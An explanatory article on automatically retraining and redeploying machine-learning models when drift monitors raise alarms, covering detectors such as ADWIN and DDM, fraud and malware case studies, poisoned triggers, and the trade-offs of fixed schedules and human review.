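# Automatic retraining and redeployment triggered by monitoring alarms: feedback loops and poisoned triggers

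## How an alarm leads to a new model

A machine-learning model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases. The rule can stop fitting them when conditions change, for example when shoppers change their habits, spammers change their wording or a sensor ages. Operators therefore run monitors, which are programs that measure some quantity, such as the share of recent predictions that were wrong, and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. In many organisations the alarm sends a message to an engineer. In others it starts a second program, which trains a new model on recent data and replaces the old one with it, without anyone's approval.

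A trigger is the rule that starts retraining. *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps* (Majidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2024) lists requests from staff, fixed schedules and the arrival of new data as triggers, along with falling performance and changes in the data, so a trigger need not be an alarm. The retraining loop is the cycle of monitoring a model in service, rebuilding it on recent data and replacing the old version.

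Engineers and researchers disagree about whether an alarm should be able to replace a model on its own. An automatic loop can respond to change without waiting for a person to notice it. But a model's outputs can influence the data from which its successor learns, and this feedback loop may carry old errors into new models. Outsiders are a further worry. Someone who can put data into the system may be able to set off the alarm, or keep it quiet, and so control when retraining happens and on what data. An alarm under that kind of control is a poisoned trigger. (Research on backdoors uses "trigger" for something else, a hidden pattern in an input that switches on a planted behaviour.)

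### One card payment, from score to new model

Card fraud is a good running example because Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, described in some detail how the detection system that their industrial partner used every day worked.

When a cardholder pays online, the terminal checks the card's status and balance, and hand-written rules block obvious frauds. A payment that passes these checks goes through. Software then adds context from the card's history, such as average spending and the place of the last purchase, and a classifier uses the enriched record to estimate the probability that the payment was fraudulent. Investigators can call only a limited number of cardholders a day, so in the simplified model of Dal Pozzolo and colleagues they receive only the *k* riskiest payments. The system also logs every input with its prediction, to be matched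 later with a label, the correct answer.

Payments get their labels in three ways, at very different speeds. Investigators label the payments they check, and these labels are recent but few. Cardholders dispute other payments only once they read their statements, and the paperwork adds more delay. Most payments are never reported, and after a set period (one month in the paper's example) the system counts them as genuine and adds them to the training data. A fraud that both the classifier and the cardholder missed is therefore labelled as genuine in the training data.

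Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system that usually updates its classifier once, at the end of the day, regardless of what has happened. An alarm-triggered version replaces this schedule with a drift detector, a statistical procedure that compares recent data or errors with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would easily explain.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) respond to an alarm by setting a training window that runs from the estimated onset of the change to the newest labelled case. This is meant to ensure that every training example comes from after the change. They delay retraining until 70% of the window has labels. In their default configuration, labels arrive 800 predictions late and the window spans 2,700 cases, so retraining can start no earlier than about 2,690 predictions after the onset.

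The old model keeps serving while the new one trains. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) includes this delay in a simulator. A retraining that starts at time *t* takes effect only after the training time and the deployment time have both passed, and no second retraining may start in between. Many published comparisons of detectors omit this delay and treat an alarm as if it repaired the model immediately.

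The next step is the release checks, which are tests that a new model or its training data must pass before the model enters service. The data may have to match an expected format before training begins. After training, the new model may have to beat the old one on a set of labelled examples or on live traffic. Sadeghian and colleagues use live traffic in two stages, giving the new model a fifth of the cases and then all of them, which engineers call a canary release. The old model stays in memory, and the system returns to it if the new model is clearly less accurate, which is called a rollback. The two stages add about 3,700 predictions to the wait, so under the default settings a replacement needs about 6,390 predictions from the onset of the change to full promotion.

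Last, the monitor has to restart, because its stored statistics describe the old model's errors. Sadeghian and colleagues reset the detector after each new model and silence it for a short burn-in period, because it otherwise tends to flag the errors a freshly trained model makes while settling in as a change in the world.

In a fully automatic design, software does all of this. It scores the payment, writes the log, matches labels to predictions as they come in, computes the detector's statistic, cuts the training window out of the log, fits the model, compares the test results with a minimum, redirects the traffic and resets the monitor. Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide describes a roughly similar pipeline, in which an unexpected data format halts the run for staff to investigate, while a significant change in the data's values starts a retraining. Investigators and cardholders still supply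 labels every day by saying which payments were fraudulent, but they have no say over which model runs. Engineers set the threshold, the length of the window and the margin by which a new model must win beforehand.

### Two kinds of drift, and a fault that resembles them

In this section, *x* is an input (a payment with its context) and *y* is the correct answer (fraud or genuine). Drift is a change over time in the data that a model processes. It can affect how often different inputs *x* occur, or how likely each answer *y* is for a given *x*.

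Drift in P(x), also called virtual drift or covariate drift, is a change in which inputs arrive, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Dasari found a clear case in a public set of 590,000 card transactions. Between the earlier and later halves, people began paying for different things in different ways, and 190 of the 428 recorded features shifted, each at a significance level below 0.001. The fraud classifier still showed no consistent loss of accuracy.

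Real drift is a change in P(y given x), which means that the correct label for a given input changes. Suppose that small late-night purchases of gift cards used to be harmless, and that a gang then starts using such purchases to test stolen card numbers. The inputs may look the same as last month's, but many of them should now be labeled fraudulent. Researchers often build artificial data with this property. In one classic test set, the points below a sine curve are positive until a chosen moment, when they all become negative, with no change in where the points fall.

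Only real drift makes the learned rule wrong, but drift in P(x) can still worsen predictions by moving inputs into regions where the model had few training examples. Both kinds can arrive suddenly, develop over weeks, or recur with the seasons. Dasari reserves "concept drift" for changes in P(y given x), whereas *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) applies the term to any change in the distribution of the data.

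Sadeghian and colleagues add another case, data corruption, which is easily mistaken for drift. A broken feed upstream might fill the "amount" column with zeros. This changes the observed P(x) but not the relation the model should learn, so a model that adapts to the zeros is learning a fault. Corruption also raises the error rate, so a detector that tracks only errors may be unable to distinguish it from real drift.

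### What a monitor can measure when labels are late

The error rate is the most direct quantity to watch, because retraining should reduce errors, but measuring it requires labels. Sadeghian and colleagues describe the result as two clocks: quantities that depend on labels lag by the label delay, while those that depend only on inputs are up to date. If most fraud labels take a month to arrive, the error rate available today for most payments is a month old.

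According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), error-based detectors compute their statistics from verified cases alone. If delay affects all cases equally, the resulting estimate is only out of date, but it is also biased if the model's own decisions determine which cases get verified. This happens in fraud detection, where investigators check the payments that the classifier flagged.

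Operators therefore turn to indirect signals, which arrive at once:

- the distribution of the inputs, such as purchase amounts or countries;
- the distribution of the predictions, such as the average fraud score per day;
- the behaviour of users, such as a jump in calls to the bank or, for a spam filter, in messages that people drag out of the junk folder.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), a paper from American Express, adapts the control charts used in factory quality inspection to detect drift in very large datasets whose labels are not immediately available.

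Without labels, a monitor can detect only changes in P(x), according to work by Greco and colleagues cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). In a benchmark by Lukats and colleagues, cited in the same paper, detectors that used no labels missed changes in P(y given x) unless P(x) changed at the same time. So a monitor of inputs could miss the gift-card gang but raise an alarm over a harmless change in shopping habits.

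One workaround estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred payments a 90% chance of being genuine, about ten should turn out to be frauds, so the expected number of errors can be computed before the labels arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which calls the time before labels arrive a blind period, points out that the estimate is valid only while the calibration holds. Real drift breaks the calibration, and the method then typically overstates the model's performance.

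### Comparing two windows: ADWIN

Most drift detectors, as Hinder and colleagues describe them, have the same basic design. The detector compares two stretches of the data stream with a statistical test and raises an alarm if the *p*-value falls below a threshold. The newer stretch usually has a fixed length and slides along with the stream. The older one, the reference window, serves as the baseline and can be one of three types. A fixed window holds, for example, the first weeks after launch. A growing window includes all the data seen so far. A sliding window follows just behind the newer stretch, so last week's data become this week's reference.

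The test can be applied to inputs, scores or errors. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, usually gets the errors. Bifet and Gavaldà published it in 2007, and it avoids having to choose a window length in advance. It keeps one window of recent results (1 for an error, 0 for a correct prediction) and considers the ways of cutting that window into an older part with *n₀* results and a newer part with *n₁*. For each cut it compares the two error rates. If they differ by at least

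ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁,

When the average results on either side of a cut in its window differ by more than a bound, ADWIN signals a change and drops old results until no cut shows a difference that large. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its true value. The operator sets δ, the tolerance for false alarms, and a smaller δ raises the bound.

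With δ = 0.002, the value chosen in Dasari's calibration, and 500 results on each side of the cut, ε is about 0.17, so the error rate must rise by about 17 percentage points before ADWIN reacts. With 5,000 results on each side, a rise of about 6 points is enough. But after 10,000 results with 5% errors spread evenly among them, ten wrong predictions in a row would satisfy the original formula, because an error rate of 100% is so far from 5% that even ten cases count as strong evidence. Software libraries often examine only some of the cuts, and only at intervals, so the exact number of wrong predictions needed varies in practice.

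### The Drift Detection Method, worked through

The Drift Detection Method, from 2004, is older and simpler. In *Learning with Drift Detection*, Gama, Medas and colleagues reasoned that a learner's error rate should fall, or at least level off, as long as the data come from the same source, so a significant rise is evidence that the source has changed.

After *i* predictions the method computes the error rate *p* and its standard deviation

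s = √( p(1 − p) / i ).

The method stores, as *p_min* and *s_min*, the values of *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. It issues a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p_min* + 2·*s_min* and signals drift at *p_min* + 3·*s_min*. Gama and colleagues associate these two levels with 95% and 99% confidence.

Suppose a fraud classifier's lowest point came at prediction 10,000, with 500 errors. Then *p_min* is 0.05 and *s_min* is 0.00218, so the warning level is 0.05436 and the alarm level is 0.05654. Suppose also that every later prediction is wrong.

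| Consecutive errors | Predictions | Total errors | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 0.05000 | 0.00218 | 0.05218 | minimum |
| 22 | 10,022 | 522 | 0.05209 | 0.00222 | 0.05430 | none |
| 23 | 10,023 | 523 | 0.05218 | 0.00222 | 0.05440 | warning |
| 45 | 10,045 | 545 | 0.05426 | 0.00226 | 0.05652 | warning continues |
| 46 | 10,046 | 546 | 0.05435 | 0.00226 | 0.05661 | alarm |

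Forty-six consecutive errors are enough to raise the alarm, although they move the overall error rate only from 5% to 5.43%. "Consecutive" here refers to the order in which labelled cases reach the detector, which may differ from the order in which people made the payments. The number of errors needed depends on how many predictions the detector has already counted. At the same 5% error rate, a detector that had counted only 1,000 predictions would raise the alarm after 14 consecutive errors, and one that had counted a million would need about 460.

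### The alarm's data become the training data

The period between the warning and the alarm matters more than the thresholds. In the design of Gama and colleagues, the new model learns only from the examples that arrive during this period. If the error rate falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes this as the usual way drift detectors work: after a warning, the system collects recent cases in a buffer and uses them to train a replacement in the background, then swaps it in when the alarm is raised.

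Discarding old examples after an alarm can help because, after real drift, they reflect the old rule and conflict with the new examples. Gama and colleagues tested the idea on eight artificial datasets whose rule changed at known points. On the dataset with the reversing sine curve, a neural network's final error was 48.9% without detection and 1.9% with it. The gains were uneven, and a perceptron, the simplest learner they tried, did slightly worse with detection on three of the eight datasets. On real price data from the Australian electricity market, a decision tree trained on the whole history had an error rate of 18.7% on the last day. Training only on the most recent 3,836 examples, which the detector selected, reduced this to 10.4%, matching the best result from an exhaustive search over 134 possible starting points. In all these tests, labels arrived immediately after each prediction,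 and nobody was trying to mislead the detector.

In the worked example, the warning comes at the 23rd error and the alarm at the 46th. The buffer holds the 24 examples from the warning through the alarm, all of which the old model got wrong. If all 24 are frauds that it had passed as genuine, the replacement trains on no genuine payments, and the simplest rule that fits its data is to call everything fraud. A milder, less abrupt change produces a larger and less lopsided training set. If the error rate rose to a steady 10%, with the errors spread evenly, the warning would come after about 460 predictions and the alarm after about 960, leaving about 500 examples, roughly nine in ten of which the old model handled correctly.

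The source of an alarm may also supply the data used to train the new model. Designers usually want this, because when the world changes, the new model should learn from the new data. It becomes a problem when the alarm comes from a broken feed or a group of people acting together, and attackers can exploit it. Designers can weaken this link, for example by training on many more cases than those that caused the alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues require labels for 70% of a 2,700-case window, which gives at least 1,890 training examples. A burst of 24 cases would make up little more than 1% of them.

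### Three ways to fail

A retraining loop can retrain a model needlessly. The 190 shifted features in Dasari's fraud data would have set off many monitors of P(x), but retraining could have had little to fix. Needless retraining uses computing time, and it can also reduce accuracy when a small buffer of recent data replaces a long history. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that drift in the inputs may trigger false alarms and force unnecessary adaptations.

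Even when an alarm correctly signals a change, it can trigger retraining on bad data. The data may include zeros from a broken feed, fraudulent transactions that the system labeled genuine because no cardholder complained, or examples that an outsider chose. The new model then fits its training data well and may pass a check against data from the same source.

The system can also fail to retrain when it should. Real drift may leave the inputs looking normal while the labels that would reveal it are still weeks away. The rise in errors may be too small for the detector to catch. ADWIN, for example, would miss a 10-point rise with 500 results on each side of the cut. An earlier retraining that is still running may block a new one. Korycki and Krawczyk add that false data in the stream can slow a model's adaptation to a genuine change. In each case the old model stays in service and keeps making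 the new mistakes, and the monitor may show nothing wrong.

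## The case for automatic retraining and release

Engineers who favour automatic retraining worry most about an old model staying in service after conditions have changed. SE-ML's *Automate Feedback Loops Between Production Monitoring and Training Pipelines*, an entry in an online catalogue of machine learning engineering practices, gives the usual reason: without an automated loop, drift goes uncorrected until someone intervenes manually, "often too late to prevent degradation". The harm done by the delay depends on how fast a model gets worse without retraining, and some of the longest measurements of this come from research on Android malware.

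### How fast a neglected model decays

Malware writers change their apps to avoid detection, while the developers of ordinary apps keep releasing updates. Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, trained a classifier on one year of apps and tested it on later ones. In six months its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76. The F1 score combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. On data from 2012 to 2018, a classifier that was never updated missed 38% of the malware on average.

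Chen and colleagues then retrained the classifier every month. Each time, they added 200 new apps labelled by analysts to the training set and tested the updated classifier on the following month's apps. With the best earlier method of choosing the 200, the classifier missed 14% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.86% of the harmless apps. With their own method, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 0.48%.

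Newer benchmarks cover a longer period. *LAMDA* (2025) contains over a million Android apps, and *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) contains 858,859. The two teams share members and drew on the same archive of apps, so their results are not independent. Both tested LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees, without ever updating it. Kamol and colleagues also tested two methods of retraining with 400 new labels a month, Chen and colleagues' method and an older one called CADE.

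| Benchmark and method | Close to the training period | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LAMDA*, LightGBM, never retrained | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| Kamol and colleagues, LightGBM, never retrained | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Kamol and colleagues, monthly retraining, method of Chen and colleagues | 95.9 | 87.0 | 70.5 |
| Kamol and colleagues, monthly retraining, CADE | 92.4 | 52.2 | 20.6 |

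The scores run from 0 to 100, and all four rows use features read from an app's files without running it. In *LAMDA*, the share of malware that LightGBM missed rose from about 2% to 64%, while the share of harmless apps it wrongly flagged stayed below 3%. Users of such a detector see few false alarms, so they may not notice how much malware it misses.

The averages don't show the large differences between years. In *LAMDA*, scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019–2022 and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. This unevenness is probably the best reason to trigger retraining with an alarm instead of a fixed schedule, because a schedule frequent enough for 2017 would have caused needless retraining in the more stable years.

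But the experiments support retraining more than they support alarms. Chen and colleagues updated their classifier on a fixed monthly schedule and relied on people for the new labels. Retraining also didn't always help. In the later years, CADE, with 400 fresh labels a month, scored below the LightGBM model that was never retrained. The two use different learners, so the comparison is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model is better.

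### Threats that spread in minutes

In the early 2000s, defenders of computer networks faced worms, programs that copy themselves between machines without human help. Intrusion detectors recognised a worm by its signature, a pattern of bytes in its traffic, and people wrote most signatures partly or wholly by hand. In 2006, Li, Sanghi and colleagues argued in *Hamsa* that this process was too slow, because a worm could compromise every vulnerable machine within hours or even minutes. They argued that software had to detect the worm, write the signature and distribute it.

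Hamsa resembles an alarm-triggered retraining loop, although it produces a signature instead of a statistical model. A classifier attached to a network router sorts traffic into a suspicious pool and a normal pool. Hamsa then looks for byte sequences that recur in the suspicious pool, and picks a set that matches most of the suspicious traffic and very little of the normal traffic. This can work even on a worm that rewrites itself at every infection, because the worm still has to include the bytes that exploit the flaw in its target. Every copy of the worm Code Red II needed "%u" and either "ida" or "idq". Hamsa produced a signature in under six seconds on an ordinary processor of the time, using a pool of 500 samples with 20% normal traffic mixed in.

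If a worm spreads in ten minutes, an hour of human review delays the retrained model until it is too late to provide any protection. This is the strongest argument for automatic release, because in such cases approval alone takes too long.

The case for automatic retraining and release applies to fewer systems than its supporters might like. Suppose the F1 score of Chen and colleagues' malware classifier had fallen by its 0.23 evenly over the six months. Each day of delay would then have lowered F1 by a little over 0.001, and a week spent reviewing a new model would have lowered it by about 0.01. An operator could reasonably accept that loss to avoid releasing a bad model. After a sudden change, the same week of review could mean a far larger loss.

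Writers on malware today tend to stress volume more than speed. *DRMD* (2025), a paper on malware detection under drift, cites an estimate from 2019 that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, far more than people can inspect. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, analysts label 200 apps a month, which at that rate would be fewer than one in a thousand. Software has to judge the rest, which is a reason to let a model classify apps without human supervision, but a person could still approve each month's new model.

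### More models than people can review

The volume argument is stronger when an organisation has many models. In *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) analysed 3,000 pipelines at Google, where a pipeline is the chain of programs that prepares data, trains a model and releases it. In just over four months, these pipelines trained more than 450,000 models for hundreds of teams working on advertising, video recommendations, maps and other products. The average pipeline updated its model seven times a day, and about 1% did so more than a hundred times a day.

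Only about one retraining in four led to a release. Reasons for not releasing a model included that it was no better than the old one, that it failed a validation check, and that the system limited how often it could release models. With 450,000 retrainings over four months, that is still roughly 900 releases a day, or a handful at most for each team. Someone could look briefly at that many models, but few teams could examine each one carefully. For a pipeline with a hundred updates a day, even a brief look at each is unrealistic.

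Automatic retraining also frees engineers for other work. Engineers interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) preferred to automate whatever they could, including regular retraining, and spend their time on work that needs judgement, such as resolving inconsistent labels. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier account of the interviews, adds that they would rather train a new model on fresh data than use advanced techniques to handle shifting data. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) makes a similar case for software that alerts engineers when retraining is needed, using a delivery company in London as its example. The engineers interviewed, however, described retraining at regular intervals, which needs no alarm.

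### What guides and vendors recommend

Google Cloud's guide to MLOps, the running of machine-learning systems in everyday service, was last reviewed in August 2024 and sorts organisations by how much of the work they automate. At level 0, staff do every step by hand and release a new model only a couple of times a year. Google accepts that this may be enough for models that rarely change, but warns that models often break in the real world. At level 1, a pipeline retrains the model on fresh data and puts the result into service automatically. Google lists the same five triggers as Majidi and colleagues, and only two of them, falling performance and changes in the data, are alarms. Whatever starts the pipeline, the new model has to perform better than the current one on test data, and perform consistently across groups such as customers in different regions. It then goes through a canary release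 or an A/B test, in which the old and new models serve different users.

Google recommends more human involvement when engineers change the pipeline's code than when an existing pipeline retrains a model on new data. At level 2, staff manually deploy new pipeline code to production after several successful runs in a test environment. Level 1 has no such manual step for retrained models. Engineers approve the pipeline once, and automated checks have to cover any data it later receives.

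SE-ML recommends a similar loop with more attention to the data. Monitors flag low-confidence predictions, unfamiliar inputs, known errors and user complaints. Before these cases enter the training set, software checks their format, completeness and labels, removes duplicates, and compares them with the existing data to confirm that they are relevant. Software may label high-confidence cases, and people label the ambiguous ones. Retraining starts on a schedule, when enough new samples have accumulated, or when a measure of drift crosses its threshold. The new model must pass the full set of evaluations, and an automatic rollback must be ready in case it does worse. SE-ML advises teams to start with something simpler, such as scheduled retraining on exported batches of flagged data.

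Vendors are less cautious. Superwise's blog post *Putting together a continuous ML stack* shows how to start retraining when live data differ from the training data. It warns that a product that cannot "automatically fix unexpected behavior" is heading for failure, but Superwise sells monitoring software and has an interest in that conclusion. According to *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, practitioners take several of their practices from vendors' documentation, and nobody knows how well these practices work because formal comparisons of monitoring strategies are lacking.

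### Retraining without release

Automatic retraining builds a new model without anyone deciding to, and automatic release puts that model into service. The products make it easy for an operator to use the first without the second. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (Eken, Pallewatta and colleagues, 2024) also treats retraining after drift and rolling out the new model "quickly and safely" as separate problems.

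Google Cloud's tutorial *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* automates retraining but not release. Its pipeline runs on a schedule or when new data arrive, stores the new model in a registry, evaluates it and sends an email. Automatic release dates back to at least 2017, when *TensorFlow-Serving* described pipelines at Google that compared a new model's outputs with those of earlier versions, checked that it would not crash the server, and put successful versions straight into service.

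The German company IntelliTrend sells models that learn the normal behaviour of a computer infrastructure and raise alerts about departures from it. Its product documentation, *Automatic Training Pipelines*, describes separate switches for retraining and redeployment. A retrained model replaces the one in service only if the operator has turned on redeployment. With both switches on, each new dataset triggers the training of a new model, which then replaces the old one with no manual step.

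IntelliTrend recommends the full loop for its two larger models, Iris Pro and Iris Ultra. Each combines several models, so its alerts change little from one retraining to the next. Retraining the smaller Iris Nano and Iris Core can noticeably change what they treat as normal. Where stable alerts matter, the company suggests leaving automatic redeployment off for these two so that someone can test each new model first. This advice concerns random variation in training, which would be a problem even if every alarm were correct and all the data were clean.

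The product retrains its model on the same schedule as it extracts data, and IntelliTrend suggests monthly as a sensible default. The company acknowledges that after a major database upgrade or the arrival of a large customer, the old model keeps producing false alerts until the next scheduled retraining, unless someone remembers to retrain it by hand. An alarm could trigger retraining automatically in these cases.

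### How common the practice is

Full automation appears to be a minority practice, but the survey evidence is thin. In early 2022, Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues asked practitioners whether their organisations followed MLOps practices, giving an automated pipeline to "re-train and deploy" models as the example (*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring*, 2024). About 71% of the 168 people who answered said no, according to *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), which draws on the same survey. Respondents also estimated that fewer than 40% of models in production had any monitoring, which would mean that most had no alarms to trigger retraining.

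The question covered retraining and deployment together, so it does not show how many of the 29% who said yes do each, and some may have had other MLOps practices in mind. The researchers recruited through partner companies and social media, and most answers came from Europe and South America. In an older survey of 331 professionals, *Who Needs MLOps* (Mäkinen, 2021), most respondents were still organising their data or building their first models, and had little need yet for frequent retraining. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) write in *Continual Learning* that many industrial settings retrain neural networks periodically or after detecting a shift, but they do not say how many. The Google pipelines that Xin and colleagues studied are therefore a poor guide to what a typical company does.

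### Better learners, not less automation

Defenders of automation argue that a learner that refuses all unfamiliar data to guard against bad data cannot adapt, because it needs unfamiliar data when the world changes. Chen and colleagues built their method on this point. They expect a new family of malware to look unlike everything in the training set, so they send the samples the classifier is least certain about to an analyst. They also tried choosing samples for labelling with the scores that an earlier system, Transcendent, used to reject samples that might have drifted.

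Li and colleagues also favored generating signatures automatically, even though they expected attackers to interfere. Attackers could send innocent traffic to the sensors to contaminate the pool of suspicious traffic, and the researchers constructed a case in which 1% of such noise was enough to mislead Polygraph, the leading earlier generator. In response, they designed an algorithm with mathematical limits on how many worms it would miss and how much innocent traffic it would block, if the worm fits their assumptions. The limit on missed worms weakens as more innocent traffic enters the suspicious pool, so it still depends on the classifier that fills the pool.

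Removing people from labelling did harm in DroidEvolver, an earlier malware detector that Chen and colleagues discuss. The system labelled new apps with its own predictions to spare analysts the work, and later research found that its classifier quickly poisoned itself.

### What has to be true

The case for automatically replacing a model when an alarm fires depends first on the alarm being informative. Google Cloud treats a significant change in the inputs as a sign that the model has gone stale. But inputs can shift without making a model worse, as they did in Dasari's card payments.

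Outsiders must also be unable to control the alarm. Li and colleagues planned for an adversary, but general engineering advice often omits this threat. SE-ML, for example, lists new user behaviour, seasonal effects and shifts between domains as causes of drift, but not deliberate manipulation.

The new data also have to be sound. Chen and colleagues assume that an analyst labels every app their method selects, but a bank has no analyst to label most of its card payments.

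If any of these assumptions fails, the release checks have to stop the resulting model. Some of the retrained models that Google never deployed had failed such checks, but the number of models stopped does not show how many bad ones got through.

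## The case for fixed schedules and human approval

Operators who do not want alarms to trigger model replacement automatically have two main alternatives. They can retrain on a fixed schedule, whatever the monitors show, or have a person find the cause of each alarm before any retraining. Both approaches have defenders among engineers who run models every day, and a team can combine them.

### Retraining by the calendar

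A cybersecurity engineer interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said the team retrained its model every day because it wanted to start simply, with a single batch job that processed the new data. Daily retraining also meant that performance would not suffer for more than a day. Among the 18 engineers in the study, the retraining interval ranged from an hour to a few months, and none described a scientific method for choosing it. One team's training jobs took three or four hours, and it started each one as soon as the last finished.

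Part of the appeal of a fixed schedule is that the interval can be chosen casually. A drift detector needs a reference window, a statistical test and a threshold, and a poor choice of any of them leads to false alarms or missed changes. An engineer in cloud computing told the interviewers that the infrastructure for alerts is not hard to build, but "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the thresholds. A schedule has only one setting, the interval, and if it is too short, the main harm is usually wasted computing. Staff also know when the next model will arrive, so they can reserve machines and be at work when it goes live.

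Noise cannot trigger retraining on a fixed schedule, and this advantage grows with the number of monitored quantities. Suppose a bank tests each of the 428 features in Dasari's card data once a day, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per test. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day would be 1 − 0.999⁴²⁸, or about 35%. A loop that retrained on any alarm would then retrain needlessly about ten times a month, while a loop on a monthly schedule would retrain once however noisy the data were. Real features are correlated, so the false alarms would probably bunch together on fewer days.

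A fixed schedule responds slowly to sudden change. If a change is equally likely on any day, a model retrained monthly will serve for about two weeks on average after the change before retraining starts, and for a month at worst. A shorter interval reduces the wait but uses more computing, and it does not make labels arrive sooner. A finance engineer in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* said that feedback always came at least two weeks late. With delays like that, a daily retraining job may have no new labels to learn from.

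An attacker can also learn the timetable. If a model's behaviour visibly changes on the first of each month, an outsider can guess when the training data are collected and submit false examples just before then, leaving little time for anyone to notice them. Retraining on random dates would make this harder, but the schedule would be less predictable. It would do little against slow poisoning, in which an attacker shifts the model in small steps over many rounds of retraining, because slow poisoning does not depend on any single date.

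Still, several of the engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* thought that frequent retraining had solved the problem of slow, natural drift. One of them could not think of an example of such drift causing trouble. The sharp drops in performance came from missing, incomplete or corrupted data, which the study calls unnatural drift. Scheduled retraining doesn't protect against bad data, because it uses whatever the log contains. But if these teams are typical, it can handle much of the natural drift, and many of the alarms that still matter will come from broken data, for which retraining is the wrong response.

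### An alarm as a request for investigation

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues argue that a team can't tell whether to intervene from the source or size of a change in the data. Internal errors can be harmless or critical, and outside changes can be ordinary fluctuations or can alter the process that the model is supposed to describe. The researchers held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail, and asked them to walk through real incidents.

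An alarm can go off because the world has changed, because a sensor or data pipeline has broken, or because an attacker is feeding the system false data. Only the first is a reason to train on the new data. A broken sensor or pipeline needs repair, and after an attack the operator has to remove the false data and block the route it came in by. According to Leest and colleagues, the evidence for each explanation is in different places, so people have to match error flags across systems, contact the teams that supply the data and ask experts in the business whether anything unusual has happened.

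Sadeghian and colleagues argue that most research on drift treats the decision as a choice between retraining and doing nothing. Their system adds an "alert" action for cases in which something seems to have changed but the conditions for retraining are not met, for example because too few labels have arrived. The system then keeps the current model in service and logs the case for escalation. The researchers set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of a retraining, because alerts take up people's time and the system could otherwise escalate without limit.

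### When euros become cents

A change of units can cause problems if nobody investigates. Suppose a bank's classifier scores 10,000 online payments a day. About 100 of them exceed €1,000, and 20 of those are fraudulent, so the classifier has learned that a large amount is a strong sign of fraud. A payment processor that handles a fifth of the traffic then updates its software and starts sending amounts in cents. A €40 payment now arrives as 4,000.

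Suppose also that 1,800 of the processor's 2,000 daily payments exceed €10. The bank's records now show all of these as amounts above 1,000. The share of payments above that mark jumps from 1% to almost 19%, and the monitor raises an alarm. The loop waits for labels and trains a new model on the recent data. If about one small payment in a thousand is fraudulent, the new model learns from the following mixture.

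| Payments recorded as above 1,000 | Per day | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Large payments from other processors | 80 | 16 |
| Large payments sent in cents | 20 | 4 |
| Small payments sent in cents | 1,780 | 2 |
| Total | 1,880 | 22 |

The fraud rate among apparently large payments has fallen from 20% to 1.2%, even though no fraudster has changed tactics. The new model therefore learns that a large amount is only a weak warning sign and gives lower scores to the 16 large frauds a day that reach the bank in the correct unit.

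This model could easily pass the release checks. If the test data come from the same feeds, they contain the same mixture. The old model now wrongly treats almost 1,800 small payments a day as large ones, so the new model will probably beat it on those data. The format check in Google's guide might not help either, because an amount in cents is still a valid number.

After the release, the monitor restarts with the mixed amounts as its normal baseline. The alarm was the only sign of the fault, and once it stops, nobody asks the processor to correct its software. A more flexible classifier might learn to interpret amounts from that processor as cents, but it would then depend on the fault. If the processor later went back to euros, the classifier would treat a €3,000 fraud as a €30 purchase, and the repair would set off a second alarm.

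A person who plotted the amounts by processor would probably see the cause within minutes, because customers do not all start spending a hundred times as much overnight. The bank could divide the affected amounts by 100, correct the log and keep the old model.

The example is invented, but engineers in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* described similar faults. In one system, half the values in a data field had been missing for a "long time". In another, the value the software used to fill gaps had become corrupted.

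An experiment by Sadeghian and colleagues suggests that retraining on bad data does not always turn out worse. They added an episode of corrupted inputs to a data stream and expected their system, which could return to an earlier model, to do better than systems that only retrained. It did roll back, but it scored lower than the other systems on a measure that subtracted penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks from the number of correct predictions. However, nobody in the simulation could repair the feed, and such a repair is the main thing a human investigator would have added.

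### Tired reviewers and long queues

The usual reply is that people do not investigate alarms this carefully for long. In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, an engineer who worked on recommender systems admitted to ignoring most alerts and estimated that 90% of them needed no immediate action. The engineer could remember only one alert in years that was critical enough to get up for at night. Dismissing every alert unread would nearly always have been right on that team, so the habit forms easily. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, also links badly set thresholds to alert fatigue, in which engineers stop responding to warnings.

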